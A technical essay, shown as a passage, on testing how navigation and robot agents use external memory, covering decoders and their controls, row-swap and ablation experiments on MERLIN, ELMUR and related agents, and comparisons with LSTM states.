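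The agent had kept the instruction, but possibly not in its external memory. Of the 1,712 numbers in the decoder's input, 1,200 came from the three reads and 512 from the predictor's LSTM. Wayne and colleagues also trained one decoder on the reads alone and another on the LSTM state alone, and an observer has to compare these to separate the two sources.

Late in the episode, a decoder could also get both colours from the camera view, because an agent that follows the instruction ends up in the right room, in front of the right object. The steps just after the text disappears are therefore better evidence than the last ones.

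#### The correct arm of the T-maze

For the T-maze with the object in a glass box, Wayne and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the correct arm from the predictor's reads. Its accuracy was nearly perfect when the box came into view, compared with 50% for guessing. The box shows only which object to find, so the information about the correct arm must have come from the agent's earlier experience.

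They removed episodes in which the agent didn't reach the correct object. In the remaining episodes, the agent always chooses the correct arm, so the decoder may be detecting where the object was or where the agent is about to go. The failed episodes could distinguish the two. If the object was on the right and the agent went left, the decoder is detecting the object's location if it outputs "right" and the agent's plan if it outputs "left". Decoding the stored rows from the first phase would also help, because the agent wrote them before it knew which object it would need.

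#### Pictures from the agent's own decoders

MERLIN's training already includes a decoder that turns a state variable back into an image. An observer can apply it to the first half of any row and see roughly what the agent stored. The second half is an average of many state variables, and the decoder was never trained on such averages.

Wayne and colleagues used this decoder to compare agents that put different weights on predicting reward. Lower weights gave cleaner images, but the agent with the best images did not perform best. They also ran the decoding in reverse, predicting the state variable from the predicted return. The predicted return explained more of the state variable's variation at higher weights. This measure is a useful addition to decoding accuracy, because a decoder can recover a fact perfectly even if that fact takes up a tiny part of the vector.

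### Layer by layer in ELMUR

*ELMUR* reports more detailed decoding results, although for a robot arm. The agent is a transformer with a separate set of memory slots in each of its four layers. It sees a cube in one of three colours, the cube disappears, and later it has to pick the cube of the same colour from three. A separate decoder for each layer and each of five time steps predicted the colour from that layer's memory.

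| Step | What has happened | First layer | Deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Memory holds random starting values | About 33% | About 33% |
| 1 | The agent has seen the cube | Already reliable | Lower with depth |
| 5 | The cube has disappeared | 100% | High |
| 10 | Three cubes are in view | 100% | 100% in the second and third, nearly 100% in the last |
| 20 | Late in the episode | Essentially perfect | Essentially perfect in the second and third, very high in the last |

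The scores at step 5 are the most informative because no cube is in view, so they show that the memory keeps the colour after the cube has disappeared. The scores don't show which slot holds the colour, because each decoder took in all of a layer's slots. The decoders were also fairly powerful, with three layers and more than 260,000 weights. A linear decoder would have shown whether the colour is stored in a simple form.

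*ELMUR* uses only successful episodes, to keep incorrect runs from confusing the results. This leaves out few runs, since the agent succeeded 89% of the time on this task in the paper's main comparison, but the failed runs would be the most useful to decode. If the colour is in memory during a failure, the agent went wrong in reading it or acting on it.

The agent's writes also rotate through three slots, one for each 20-step segment. This rotation isn't evidence of learning, because it follows from the least-recently-used rule the designers chose. The rule fills the first empty slot and, once all are full, updates the one that has gone unused the longest. An agent with random weights would produce the same rotation. The rule does help performance, since agents trained without it scored 0.43 instead of 1.00.

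### Controls for a decoding result

High accuracy on held-out data can have several explanations besides a memory that learned to store the fact. Each control tests one of them. A low score on any of the first three controls, or a high score on unseen mazes, rules out the explanation in the last column:

| Control | What the observer does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | Feeds the same observations through a network with random weights and decodes its memory | The architecture stores the fact without any training |
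| Shuffled labels | Swaps the answers between mazes at random and trains the decoder again | The decoder can learn arbitrary answers, or test data leaked into training |
| Current observation | Trains the decoder on the encoded camera view from the same step | The fact is visible at that moment |
| Unseen mazes | Tests the decoder on mazes that it never saw in training | The decoder only learned the answers for particular mazes |

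The untrained agent is a hard test because a decoder can often learn to tell a red cube from a blue one using its memory. Random weights scramble the image, but the two colours still produce different numbers. *ELMUR* describes a different control, the memory at step 0, before the agent has seen any cube. This control shows that the colour did not leak in from somewhere else, but not that training taught the agent to store it.

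When shuffling labels, the observer has to move the answers between whole mazes, so that every row of a maze gets the same wrong answer. If the split has the fault described earlier, with rows from every maze in both sets, the decoder will still score close to 100%, which exposes the fault. Giving each row its own random answer would drop the score to chance and hide the fault.

Wayne and colleagues used the current-observation control when they decoded the goal's position, training some decoders on the image encoder's output alone. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents whose observations include text, comparing a model's hidden states with surface text and observable metadata. It presents its findings as predictive, not causal.

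Shchendrigin and colleagues add a comparison of the memory before and after a write. Their agent has an LSTM and a ten-slot memory, and it walks through a series of corridors, each with a new cue. On episodes held out from training, a linear decoder recovered the new cue from the memory with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 just before the write and 0.99 just after it. Accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect, so the write must have put the cue there. An untrained agent might show the same increase, so this comparison complements the other controls but doesn't replace them.

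In the harder mazes, where symbols can reverse the cue or cancel the next symbol, decoding from the memory scored 0.85 for the original cue, but only 0.59 for whether a reversal was in force and 0.47 for whether a cancellation was. Shchendrigin and colleagues interpret this as the memory storing the cue while the LSTM tracks the symbols. However, decoding from the LSTM state scored higher on all three, including 0.98 for the cue. Decoding the memory alone would not have shown that the LSTM also held the cue, in a form that was easier to decode.

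### Memory that needs no trained decoder

Penzkofer, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, avoid the question of how much work the decoder does by fixing the code in advance. Their agent's memory is a single vector of 571 numbers, so it is a recurrent state and has no rows to log. Every kind of object has a fixed vector, and so does every position in the agent's view. A fixed operation binds each object to its position, and the sum of these pairs represents the view. The memory then changes by a fixed rule:

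mₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ C mₜ

Here xₜ is the view, C is a fixed matrix that marks everything already in memory as one step older, and γ is 0.95. To see what is at a position, an observer reverses the binding and compares the result with the known object vectors.

Over 1,000 steps, this recovered 78.5% of the current view correctly. Most of the errors came from earlier views that were still in the sum. This is a rather poor test of memory, because an object that the agent remembers but can no longer see counts as an error.

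Penzkofer and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to predict which of two objects the agent had to find. It scored 98.8% on their agent's final state and 79.3% on that of an agent with a Mamba network, a newer kind of recurrent network. Always guessing the more common object would score 51.6%. But the Mamba agents also earned less reward, and their decoding scores varied widely between training runs. Some of them may not have learned the task, which would leave less in their states to decode.

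Using the final state is a problem for both agents because a successful agent is by then standing next to its target object, and the latest view enters the memory at full strength. Training a decoder on that view alone would show how much of the 98.8% depends on memory.

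## Testing whether behaviour depends on what is read

Suppose a decoder finds "blue" in row 3, and the policy puts 0.9 of its read weight on row 3 when the teal goal comes into view. The agent then correctly enters the teal goal. It might have done so even with row 3 erased, for example if its LSTM also held the colour. To find out, an observer has to change the trained agent's memory and see whether the agent behaves differently.

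### The dispute over attention weights

A read weighting is a kind of attention. In a language model, attention gives each word of a text a weight and takes the weighted average of the words' vectors. Researchers have argued at length about whether these weights show which words mattered.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on a range of language tasks. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that led to equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

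Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed comparing the learned weights with equal ones, and measuring how much the weights vary between training runs. They also trained entire models to produce misleading weights, then tested those weights in a separate diagnostic model. The misleading weights did poorly there, so they concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explaining models.

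Finding different read weights that give the same output is weak evidence that behaviour does not depend on what is read. If the agent wrote both row 3 and row 4 with the sign in view, both may hold the colour. If they do, moving the weight from row 3 to row 4 changes the weighting a lot but the returned vector very little, and the agent may still depend on the colour.

Later work moved on without settling the dispute. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for measuring how much each input mattered with input saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. For a memory, one such measure would be the gradient of an action's probability with respect to each row. It could be computed even for Neural Map's global read, which has no attention weights to log, but it only describes the effect of very small changes to a row.

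Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked how far attention increases people's trust and reliance. They considered only tasks where attention agreed well with feature importance, and still concluded that attention does not work as an explanation. This finding matters less for a memory log, since people can trust a heat map that is wrong.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judges that the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour is unlikely to end soon. It also warns that changing attention weights without retraining can bias a test. The trained network may never have received vectors like those the changed weights produce, so its performance may drop because the input is unfamiliar, even if the altered information was irrelevant. Every intervention on a memory carries the same risk.

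### From blanking the store to editing one fact

An observer can change a memory in several ways. The table runs from the bluntest to the most precise.

| Change | Result that counts as use | Damage that could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the store | The agent reaches goals as often as before, but picks the correct one only half the time | The agent also loses its record of the maze, or acts oddly on a vector of zeros |
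| Shuffle the rows | Choices get worse although every stored vector is still there | The next write overwrites a row that the agent needs |
| Block one head | Choices get much worse than when the observer blocks another head | The policy receives an input that it never met in training |
| Swap one row between episodes | The agent picks the goal that matches the new row | The new row brings other facts with it, such as the shape of a different corridor |
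| Edit one fact | The choice follows the edited fact, and a random edit of the same size has little effect | The edit produces a vector unlike any that the agent writes |

After blanking the memory, the observer should count episodes where the agent goes to a wrong goal separately from episodes that run out of time. An agent that wanders until the episode ends may have lost its record of which corridors it had tried. Replacing the whole store with one from another episode avoids giving the agent an unusual input of zeros, but it gives the agent a false record of the maze.

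Shuffling the rows is of limited use because content lookup ignores their order. If rows 3 and 30 trade places, their weights trade places too, and the weighted average stays the same. In MERLIN, shuffling the written rows therefore leaves the next read unchanged, so it tests the observer's code rather than the agent.

In a DNC, the observer can shuffle the rows and leave the temporal link matrix unchanged. This disrupts only the heads that follow links, if the usage values move with their rows. In Neural Map, a shuffle scrambles the layout for the global read but has no immediate effect on a context read with the same query. In MERLIN, the observer can instead shuffle only the second halves of the rows, which separates what the agent saw from what happened next. This shuffle also changes how well each row matches the query, so the observer should check how the read weights changed.

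Replacing a head's output with the vector the same head returned at a similar moment in another episode is a better way to block it than using zeros. In MERLIN, the predictor's heads affect the policy only through the next state variable, so the observer has to block them for at least one step before the choice. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, another head may have fetched the same memory row.

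The most precise change uses the decoder itself. If a logistic regression with weights w and constant b finds the colour in a row m, the observer can replace the row with

m′ = m − 2 (w · m + b) w / (w · w)

The edit reverses the sign of w · m + b, so a row that the decoder classified as blue with probability 0.95 now gets 0.05. The component of the row at right angles to w doesn't change. If the agent switches goals, and an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have this effect, the policy depends on something that the edit changed. A null result is weaker evidence, because the decoder may have found one trace of the colour while the policy uses another.

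### Swapping the sign's row

The coloured-sign maze suits a row swap because the agent's choice between two goals shows which colour it acted on. The experiment could run like this:

1. Run the trained agent through 200 mazes with a blue sign. Just after the sign leaves its view, save the complete state of the simulator, the agent and the random-number generator.
2. Restart from the saved state with no change. The agent should do exactly what it did before.
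3. Restart again, but replace the rows written with the sign in view by the corresponding rows from another episode with a blue sign.
4. Do the same with rows from an episode with a green sign.
5. Record which goal the agent enters, and how much weight it puts on the replaced rows when a goal comes into view.

Here are invented results for three imaginary agents. Each figure is the percentage of episodes in which the agent enters the teal goal, which is correct for the blue sign it saw.

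| Replacement rows (invented data) | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| From another blue sign | 94% | 61% | 95% |
| From a green sign | 9% | 58% | 95% |

Suppose that with the green rows, agent A enters the red goal in 87% of episodes and neither goal in 4%. Then the agent acts on the colour in the replaced rows. Damage to its memory alone would not send it to the red goal so reliably, and rows from another blue sign barely affected its performance.

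Agent B gets worse with any replacement. Its success falls from 96% to 58% with the green rows, but it falls nearly as much with rows from the other blue sign. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes from something other than the colour, perhaps a mismatch between the new rows and the rest of the maze. Without the blue-sign test, an observer might conclude that the agent reads the colour there.

Agent C is the hardest to interpret. Its policy may never have read the replaced rows, which the observer could check in the logged weights. Its LSTM may have kept the colour from when the sign was in view, in which case the observer would need to swap the LSTM state as well. Other rows may also contain the colour.

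The last possibility is a real concern in both Neural Map and MERLIN. Every write in Neural Map takes the global read as an input, so the agent could copy the colour into each new cell it visits. In MERLIN, the retroactive average adds information about the sign to earlier rows. If the sign stays in view for ten steps, those steps contribute about a third of the second half of the row written just before the sign appeared, once that half is complete. A swap that doesn't change these rows would leave much of the evidence in memory.

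The observer also has to replace enough of the content the agent reads. If the agent puts a weight of 0.44 on row 3, 0.36 on row 4 and the rest elsewhere, swapping row 3 alone changes less than half of the read. In a Neural Map variant with separate key and value halves, the observer can swap only the value half, which leaves the read weights for a given query unchanged.

### What MERLIN's ablations test

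Wayne and colleagues report what they call lesions to MERLIN. In neuroscience, a lesion usually means damage to a brain that has already learned. Here the researchers removed a part of the design and plotted how the reduced agent learned, so these are retrained ablations. They tried four:

- They removed the external memory, which left the predictor and the policy with separate LSTMs and no shared store.
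- They removed the decoders for observations and the cost on surprising observations, so the predictor learned only to predict the return.
- They removed the decoder for the return and kept the others.
- They removed the retroactive half of each row.

Every removal from MERLIN hurt either final performance or learning speed on the tested tasks. The agent depended critically on its memory and on predicting the return together with the observations. The retroactive half mattered least, though without it the agent learned more slowly and its final performance was modestly lower.

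These results show which parts help an agent learn the tasks, but they are weaker evidence of what a trained MERLIN does with a particular row. An agent trained without the retroactive halves may have found another way to connect a landmark with the goal, while a full MERLIN might fail badly if those halves were blanked after training. Conversely, removing the observation decoders changes what the agent learns to store, so the poor result does not mean that the trained policy uses those decoders when it acts. Similarly, EgoMap did just as well when retrained without its attention read, but an EgoMap agent trained with that read may still depend on it.

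None of the task analyses that Wayne and colleagues list alters the memory of a trained MERLIN. Parisotto and Salakhutdinov made heat maps of Neural Map, and Khan and colleagues plotted a DNC navigator's memory, also without changing the trained agents.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of test on one system, a language model trained to save notes in files because its earlier work drops out of the text it can see. This agent succeeded on 54.4% of test tasks. A new agent, trained while allowed to keep only one short continuation file, succeeded on 41.8%. Imposing the same limit on the first agent without retraining it lowered success on the shopping tasks and raised it on the other three kinds. The first agent's dependence on its other files therefore varied by task, which the retrained agent's average could not show.

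### Sending credit to the moments that the agent reads

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* introduced Temporal Value Transport, a learning rule for the Reconstructive Memory Agent. During training, the rule uses the agent's memory reads to determine which past actions get credit for a later reward.

Most agents discount distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.96 per step, a reward 450 steps (30 seconds) away counts for about one hundred-millionth of its value. An agent therefore has almost no incentive to look for information it will need only after such a delay.

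The rule acts when the sharpness β of a read rises above a threshold. It takes the step t′ at which β peaks and adds a made-up reward to earlier steps:

r(t) ← r(t) + α w(t′, t) V(t′ + 1)

Here r(t) is the reward at an earlier step t, w(t′, t) is the weight the read put on the memory from that step, and V is the agent's prediction of future reward. The discount α is 0.9 in one of the tasks. The rule skips the most recent 25 steps, which ordinary learning can handle. As an invented example, if a read at step 526 puts 0.8 of its weight on the memory from step 10 and the agent predicts a reward of 10, step 10 receives 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2.

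The main test was the harder colour-matching task, in which the agent must first search two rooms for the square. When each apple collected between the search and the choice was worth five points, no agent without the new rule learned to search for the square. The Reconstructive Memory Agent without the rule scored about 4.5 on the final choice, slightly better than guessing, because it sometimes saw the square by accident. With the rule, it learned to seek out the square and face it. Strong reads appeared early in training, before the agent reliably earned the final reward.

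If those reads had returned to arbitrary moments, the rule would have rewarded arbitrary actions. The result is therefore good evidence that the reads returned to the part of the episode with the square. It is weaker evidence that they returned to the exact steps, because spreading the credit evenly over the whole search could still have given more credit to episodes in which the agent found the square. Training another agent with evenly spread credit would show how much the precision of the reads contributed.

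The test also provides little evidence about whether the finished policy acts on a read. In the task with a key and a locked door, the agent trained with the rule learned to pick up the key, which the comparison agents did not do reliably. But the policy does not need the recalled memory at the door, so the rule can work even when a read only helps to predict the reward.

Reads of irrelevant moments harm learning because they give credit to the wrong actions. On tasks without such long delays, the agent with the rule generally did about as well as the agent without it, though it did slightly worse on one task.

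Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, addressed the same problem without using reads. Their method keeps a vector for every past state of the episode and trains a network to predict the current reward from them:

predicted reward at step t = g(sₜ) Σ c(sₖ) + b(sₜ)

The sum adds the contributions c(sₖ) of all earlier states sₖ. The gate g, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts at this step, and b is the contribution of the current state. In a chain of 17 positions, visiting one position led to a reward after the agent had left the chain, and c spiked at that position. An observer could calculate c for each row of a navigation agent's memory and check whether the agent reads the rows with high values. But c is a learned association, so a high value does not prove that the state caused the reward.

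### Information kept in the environment

A null result from a row swap may also mean that the information isn't in the agent at all. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze with a wide corridor (*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, 2020). A grass or sand tile at the start indicated whether the reward was at the left or right end. One of their two agents had an LSTM, and the other had no internal memory.

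Both agents reached the correct end in at least 97% of undisturbed runs. Déletang and colleagues then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor.

| Agent | Correct after grass, no push | Correct after sand, no push | Correct after grass, with push | Correct after sand, with push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With LSTM | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| No internal memory | 99.0% | 97.7% | 10.7% | 0.4% |

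The agent without memory had walked along the wall on the side of the reward, so it could tell from its position which way to turn. After the push, it usually went to the wrong end, while the agent with the LSTM still went to the correct one. Chen and colleagues' robot had used its distance from the walls in a similar way, but here the push demonstrates this strategy in trained agents.

Neither of Déletang and colleagues' agents had an external memory, but an agent with one could also use its position to remember which way to turn. Its log might still look like convincing evidence that it used the memory, with a row written beside the sign and a sharp read of that row at the junction. Swapping the row would change nothing, because the agent's position against the wall determines the turn. The observer would also need to push the agent out of position. If it goes the wrong way after a push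 but not after a swap, the information was in its position.

Agents can also use marks on the ground. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid, with or without a visible path. Agents that could see the shortest path and had 16 learned weights per action did at least as well as agents with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, agents of this type needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal.

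The experimenters drew the shortest path, and it shows the way to the goal, so it is closer to a signpost than to a memory. Larger agents also received more of the view, starting from a 4 by 4 patch of pixels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. Martin and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment in which each agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. With the trail visible, agents with 256 weights per action matched or beat larger agents without a trail. The evidence at 400 weights was weaker.

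These agents had no memory store to inspect either. But if a navigation agent with an external memory relied on its own trail, the record of where it had been would be on the floor and in its camera images, not in the write log. An observer can test for this by erasing the trail from the images and leaving the memory unchanged.

### Paired interventions on robots

The most careful recent experiments on memory come from research on robots and language models. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action systems, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran each task several times from the same random seed, changing the memory differently each time, and counted how often the outcome switched between success and failure.

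Counting the outcomes that switch between success and failure reveals effects that don't show up in the average success rate. If a change turns 10 successes into failures and 10 failures into successes, the success rate stays the same although 20 outcomes changed.

One experiment used a colour-matching task in which the robot could read records from an earlier attempt. Over 388 pairs of runs, the results were:

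| Change to the stored records | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% |
| Smallest possible numerical change | 11.9% |
| Record with the same colour | 13.1% |
| Record with a different colour | 14.2% |

The last row of the table does not by itself show that the robot uses the remembered colour, because a meaningless change to the numbers had nearly as large an effect. Averaged over the two versions of the task, a different colour changed only 1.0 percentage point more outcomes than the same colour did (90% confidence interval about −2.3 to 4.4).

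This isn't strong evidence that such robots can't use memory. The task showed the colour again on the second attempt, so the robot did not need the old record. The robot also performed close to chance, at 34.0% with three colours and 23.5% with five. In up to 30% of runs, it retrieved no intact replacement record for at least one decision. The smallest numerical change went through an installation routine that the exact copy bypassed, so the routine may account for part of the 11.9%.

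Luo, Xie and colleagues also built a test that does require memory. The robot first sees which of two drawers holds an object, and later episodes add other records. It must then commit to one of the closed drawers. Over 202 trials, the robot chose the correct drawer 53.0% of the time without memory and 100% with it, and success at the whole task rose from 39.1% to 74.3%. With shuffled records, it chose correctly only 51.5% of the time. The failures that remained with full memory came from the robot's movements, since it always chose the correct drawer.

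In a separate test of 401 trials, replacing a record with one containing the same fact changed none of the decisions, while replacing it with one containing a different fact changed all 401. This is exactly the pattern of the imaginary agent A. However, the reader was a simple scripted rule working on curated records, so the test shows that the method can detect the use of a fact, but not that a trained policy uses one.

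### Records that never reach the reader

Changing a record can have no effect because the system never retrieves it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, measured how often this happens in language models that answer questions about long conversations. In their main test, the retriever never fetched 54% of the memories the answers required. When they randomly removed memories from the store, the set that reached the model did not change in 52.2% of cases.

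They express the effect of a memory on the answer to a given question as a product:

effect of storing it = probability of retrieving it × effect once retrieved

If a memory has zero probability of being retrieved, the experiment measures zero effect for it, even if reading it would have supplied the answer. Behnam and Wang therefore intervened on retrieval. They reserved some slots in the model's input for memories chosen at random with known probabilities, then compared answers with and without each memory.

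Each method was scored by how often it gave a required memory a higher estimated value than an unneeded one. Guessing would score 50%. Randomising the store scored 54%, and randomising retrieval scored 66%. The two methods were almost equal for memories that the retriever already found at least 80% of the time. The advantage of randomising retrieval came from memories that the retriever otherwise never fetched.

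A softmax gives every row some weight, but a weight of 0.001 has much the same effect as zero. The Reconstructive Memory Agent reads only the 50 best matches, so all other rows get a weight of exactly zero. An observer can still test a row with little or no weight by changing the read and leaving the store alone. In the coloured-sign maze, this means forcing the policy's head to put all its weight on the sign's row. If the agent then chooses correctly in episodes it had got wrong, it could use the colour but had failed to fetch it. The forced read may be sharper than any in the agent's training, so the observer should also force reads of other rows as a control.

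### Blank and mismatched notes

Luo, Mao and colleagues also altered their coding agent's saved files at the first point where it could no longer see its earlier work. Blanking the files cut average success by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing their contents with notes from a mismatched task cut it by 11.5 points. Success fell most on the shopping tasks.

After the replacement, the agent still finds files full of ordinary notes, so the drop in success can't be a reaction to empty files. However, using notes from the wrong task removes the useful information and may also mislead the agent, and the reported comparison doesn't include a replacement that keeps the important facts but changes the wording. The result shows that the agent's success depends on what the files contain, but it doesn't identify which facts the agent uses.

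### Applying the tests to a navigation agent

Navigation agents are in some ways easier to test than robots or coding agents, because a simulator can restart from the same state and the choice of a goal or a door is easy to separate from the steering. This separation matters because Luo, Xie and colleagues found that repeating identical instructions to one robot system changed about 27% of its outcomes.

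MERLIN samples both its state variables and its actions at random, so an observer should reuse the same random numbers in each paired run. Even then, one different step can send the agent down another corridor and change everything it sees afterwards. The comparison should therefore include the smallest numerical change, as in the robot study, and count how often the agent chooses each goal instead of comparing its paths.

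MERLIN's T-maze would be a good place to start, because the policy's own read head retrieves a memory of the object in the glass box just before the agent chooses a door. The simulator can create a matching episode with the two objects swapped between the arms. The observer would replace the memory rows from the first phase with those from the matching episode and leave the LSTM states unchanged. The control would use rows from another run with the objects in their original arms. If the agent opens the wrong door after the first replacement and the right one after the control, its choice depends on the object's location as stored in memory.

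## Comparing an external memory with an LSTM state

Wayne and colleagues compared the two kinds of memory by trying to decode the goal's position from MERLIN, from RL-MEM, which has an external memory but learns from reward alone, and from RL-LSTM, which has no external memory. The decoder worked best on MERLIN, but MERLIN differs from the other agents in training and task success as well as memory.

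### Decoding the goal's position in MERLIN's mazes

The test used the same large mazes as the read-head analysis, on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. For each agent, Wayne and colleagues trained a decoder with one hidden layer of 256 units to give each cell a probability of containing the goal. The error was the average distance from the predicted cells to the true one, counted along the grid's two axes, so a cell two across and one up is three units away.

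MERLIN's average error was 1.67 units, or less than one unit along each axis. Always guessing the middle of the grid would be off by about 7.5 units if the goal were equally likely to be in any cell. The error fell as MERLIN made more trips to the goal, so the agent seems to have combined information from several visits. Decoding from RL-LSTM and RL-MEM was less accurate. Decoding from the agents' image encoders was also less accurate, so MERLIN's result doesn't just reflect what was on screen.

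The decoders had very different inputs, though, and the agents had very different success in these mazes:

| Agent | What the decoder received | Total numbers | Goal visits in 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERLIN | State variable (200), LSTM output (512), three reads (1,200) | 1,912 | 24 |
| RL-MEM | LSTM output (512), three reads (600) | 1,112 | 11 |
| RL-LSTM | LSTM output (512) | 512 | 11 |

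The figure of 1.67 units therefore describes MERLIN's whole predictor, and 712 of the 1,912 numbers came from outside the external memory. Decoding each part separately would show which parts encode the goal's position.

The decoder for RL-LSTM received only half of the agent's memory, the hidden vectors of the two LSTM layers but not the cell vectors. A closed output gate can keep a value in the cell vector out of the hidden vector, so the goal's position could have been in the cell vectors.

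MERLIN's more frequent visits also make decoding easier. MERLIN took about 56 steps per visit and the other agents about 123, so the last ten steps before the goal made up 18% of MERLIN's time and 8% of theirs. During those steps, the agent's position is a good guess at the goal's position.

The biggest problem is that RL-LSTM's state may not have contained the goal's position. Of the three agents, only MERLIN got faster at reaching the goal on later visits. If RL-LSTM never learned to store the position, no decoder could find it in the state. The comparison would then show that RL-LSTM failed to store the position, but not how readable the position is in an LSTM state that does contain it.

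### The external memory or the training?

RL-MEM's results are the best evidence of what the external memory contributes by itself. The table gives the average number of goal visits in 90 seconds for all four navigation tasks, along with the scores of two professional game testers.

| Task | MERLIN | RL-MEM | RL-LSTM | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five rooms | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
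| The same, without a skyline | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Large mazes | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

RL-MEM and RL-LSTM tied on every task, so giving a reward-trained agent 1,350 rows of memory made no difference to its average score. Wayne and colleagues also trained both agents over windows ten times as long, so that a reward could influence what the agents learned to store up to 13 seconds earlier. This raised their scores in the navigation tasks, but not to MERLIN's level.

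It is tempting to conclude that MERLIN's lead comes entirely from its predictive training. However, MERLIN also did much worse when retrained without its external memory, although it still learned to predict. The four agents fill in a simple two-by-two design:

| | Trained on reward alone | Also trained to predict |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM only | RL-LSTM | MERLIN without its external memory |
| LSTM and external memory | RL-MEM | MERLIN |

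Judging by the scores, an external memory helps an agent that learns to predict but does little for one that learns from reward alone. The goal-decoding test covered only three of these agents and left out MERLIN without its external memory. Testing that agent could have shown whether the full MERLIN's advantage in decoding comes from its external memory or from predictive training. If the goal's position were as easy to decode from that agent's LSTMs as from the full MERLIN, predictive training would account for the whole advantage.

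The choice of predictions probably matters too. Wayne and colleagues tested UNREAL, an earlier agent trained with different extra predictions, and it scored below all three of their own agents.

### How much each memory can hold

MERLIN's external memory has 1,350 rows of 400 numbers, or 540,000 in total. An LSTM with two layers of 256 units carries 2 × (256 + 256) = 1,024 numbers from one step to the next, so the external memory is more than 500 times as large.

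This gap is unlikely to explain the decoding result. Specifying one of 225 cells takes less than eight bits, which 1,024 numbers can easily hold. The gap is also much smaller when the agent chooses an action, because MERLIN's policy receives only one 400-number vector from memory.

The extra room matters more for details whose relevance becomes clear only later. In the T-maze with the glass box, for example, the agent passes two objects long before it learns which one it has to find. MERLIN stores both, while an LSTM has to fit them into the same 1,024 numbers as everything else and keep them there through the long corridor.

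An observer can avoid this limit by saving the LSTM state at every step. Over 1,350 steps, this gives an archive of about 1.4 million numbers, which is larger than MERLIN's memory. But the agent can't access that archive. A decoder might find a blue sign in the LSTM state from step 300 even if the agent has forgotten the sign by step 1,000. MERLIN can still read the sign at that point if it is stored in row 300 of its memory.

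### Position in the LSTM states of maze and city agents

Several studies have found spatial information in agents that have only an LSTM. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) used a linear decoder to predict which square of a maze the agent was in. They compared agents with no memory, one LSTM layer and two LSTM layers. The two-layer agent also received its velocity, last action and last reward, and was also trained to use its LSTM state to predict the distance to surfaces in view. The decoder used only the last layer's hidden vector, which has 256 numbers.

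| Maze | Squares to choose from | No memory | Plain LSTM | Two-layer LSTM with depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, goal always in one place | 50 | 64.3% | 88.6% | 95.4% |
| Large, goal always in one place | 135 | 55.6% | 80.4% | 94.0% |
| Small, goal moves between episodes | 50 | 51.8% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
| Large, goal moves between episodes | 135 | 30.0% | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| I-shaped, goal in one of four arms | 77 | 42.2% | 87.8% | 62.3% |

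In the small maze with a moving goal, decoding from the plain LSTM's state worked no better than decoding from the image features of the agent without memory. The two-layer agent raised accuracy by 34 points without an external memory. MERLIN showed the same kind of improvement over RL-LSTM, and here it came from the training, the extra inputs and the second layer.

An agent needs less memory to track its own position than the goal's, because its current view usually contains clues to where it is. Even the agent without memory scored 64.3% in the smallest fixed maze. But the decoder's predictions became less certain each time the simulator moved the two-layer agent to a new starting point, then recovered as the agent walked around. This suggests that the LSTM state combined several views. These figures come from the highest-scoring agent out of 64 training runs for each design and maze, so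 they are not typical.

The pattern reverses in the I-shaped maze, where the plain LSTM agent had the state that was easiest to decode but scored 203 points to the two-layer agent's 269. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the better agents took advantage of the maze's symmetry. Reaching diagonally opposite arms takes the same sequence of turns, so the agent can use one plan for both.

Reducing the LSTM's cell vectors to two dimensions gave some support for this. The plain LSTM's vectors formed four clusters, one for each goal, while those of another two-layer agent formed only two, each covering a pair of opposite arms. The other LSTM layer may have stored which goal was current. An agent can therefore become better at a task while the decoded layer becomes less informative about position.

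City navigation gave weaker results. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) trained agents on street-level photographs to travel to goals up to five kilometres away in cities such as London. An LSTM with 256 units received the images and a description of the goal's location. A decoder with one hidden layer predicted the direction to the goal from the LSTM's state with an average error of about 60°, compared with 90° for random guesses. The decoder could also follow the agent's position through London, but noisily. The researchers concluded that the state held some directional information but nothing like a coordinate map.

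The agents could still reach their goals, perhaps because the map was in the network's weights. They trained for billions of steps in cities that never changed, so they had little need to rebuild the layout in the LSTM state on every trip. They also received the goal description at every step, so they didn't have to remember it.

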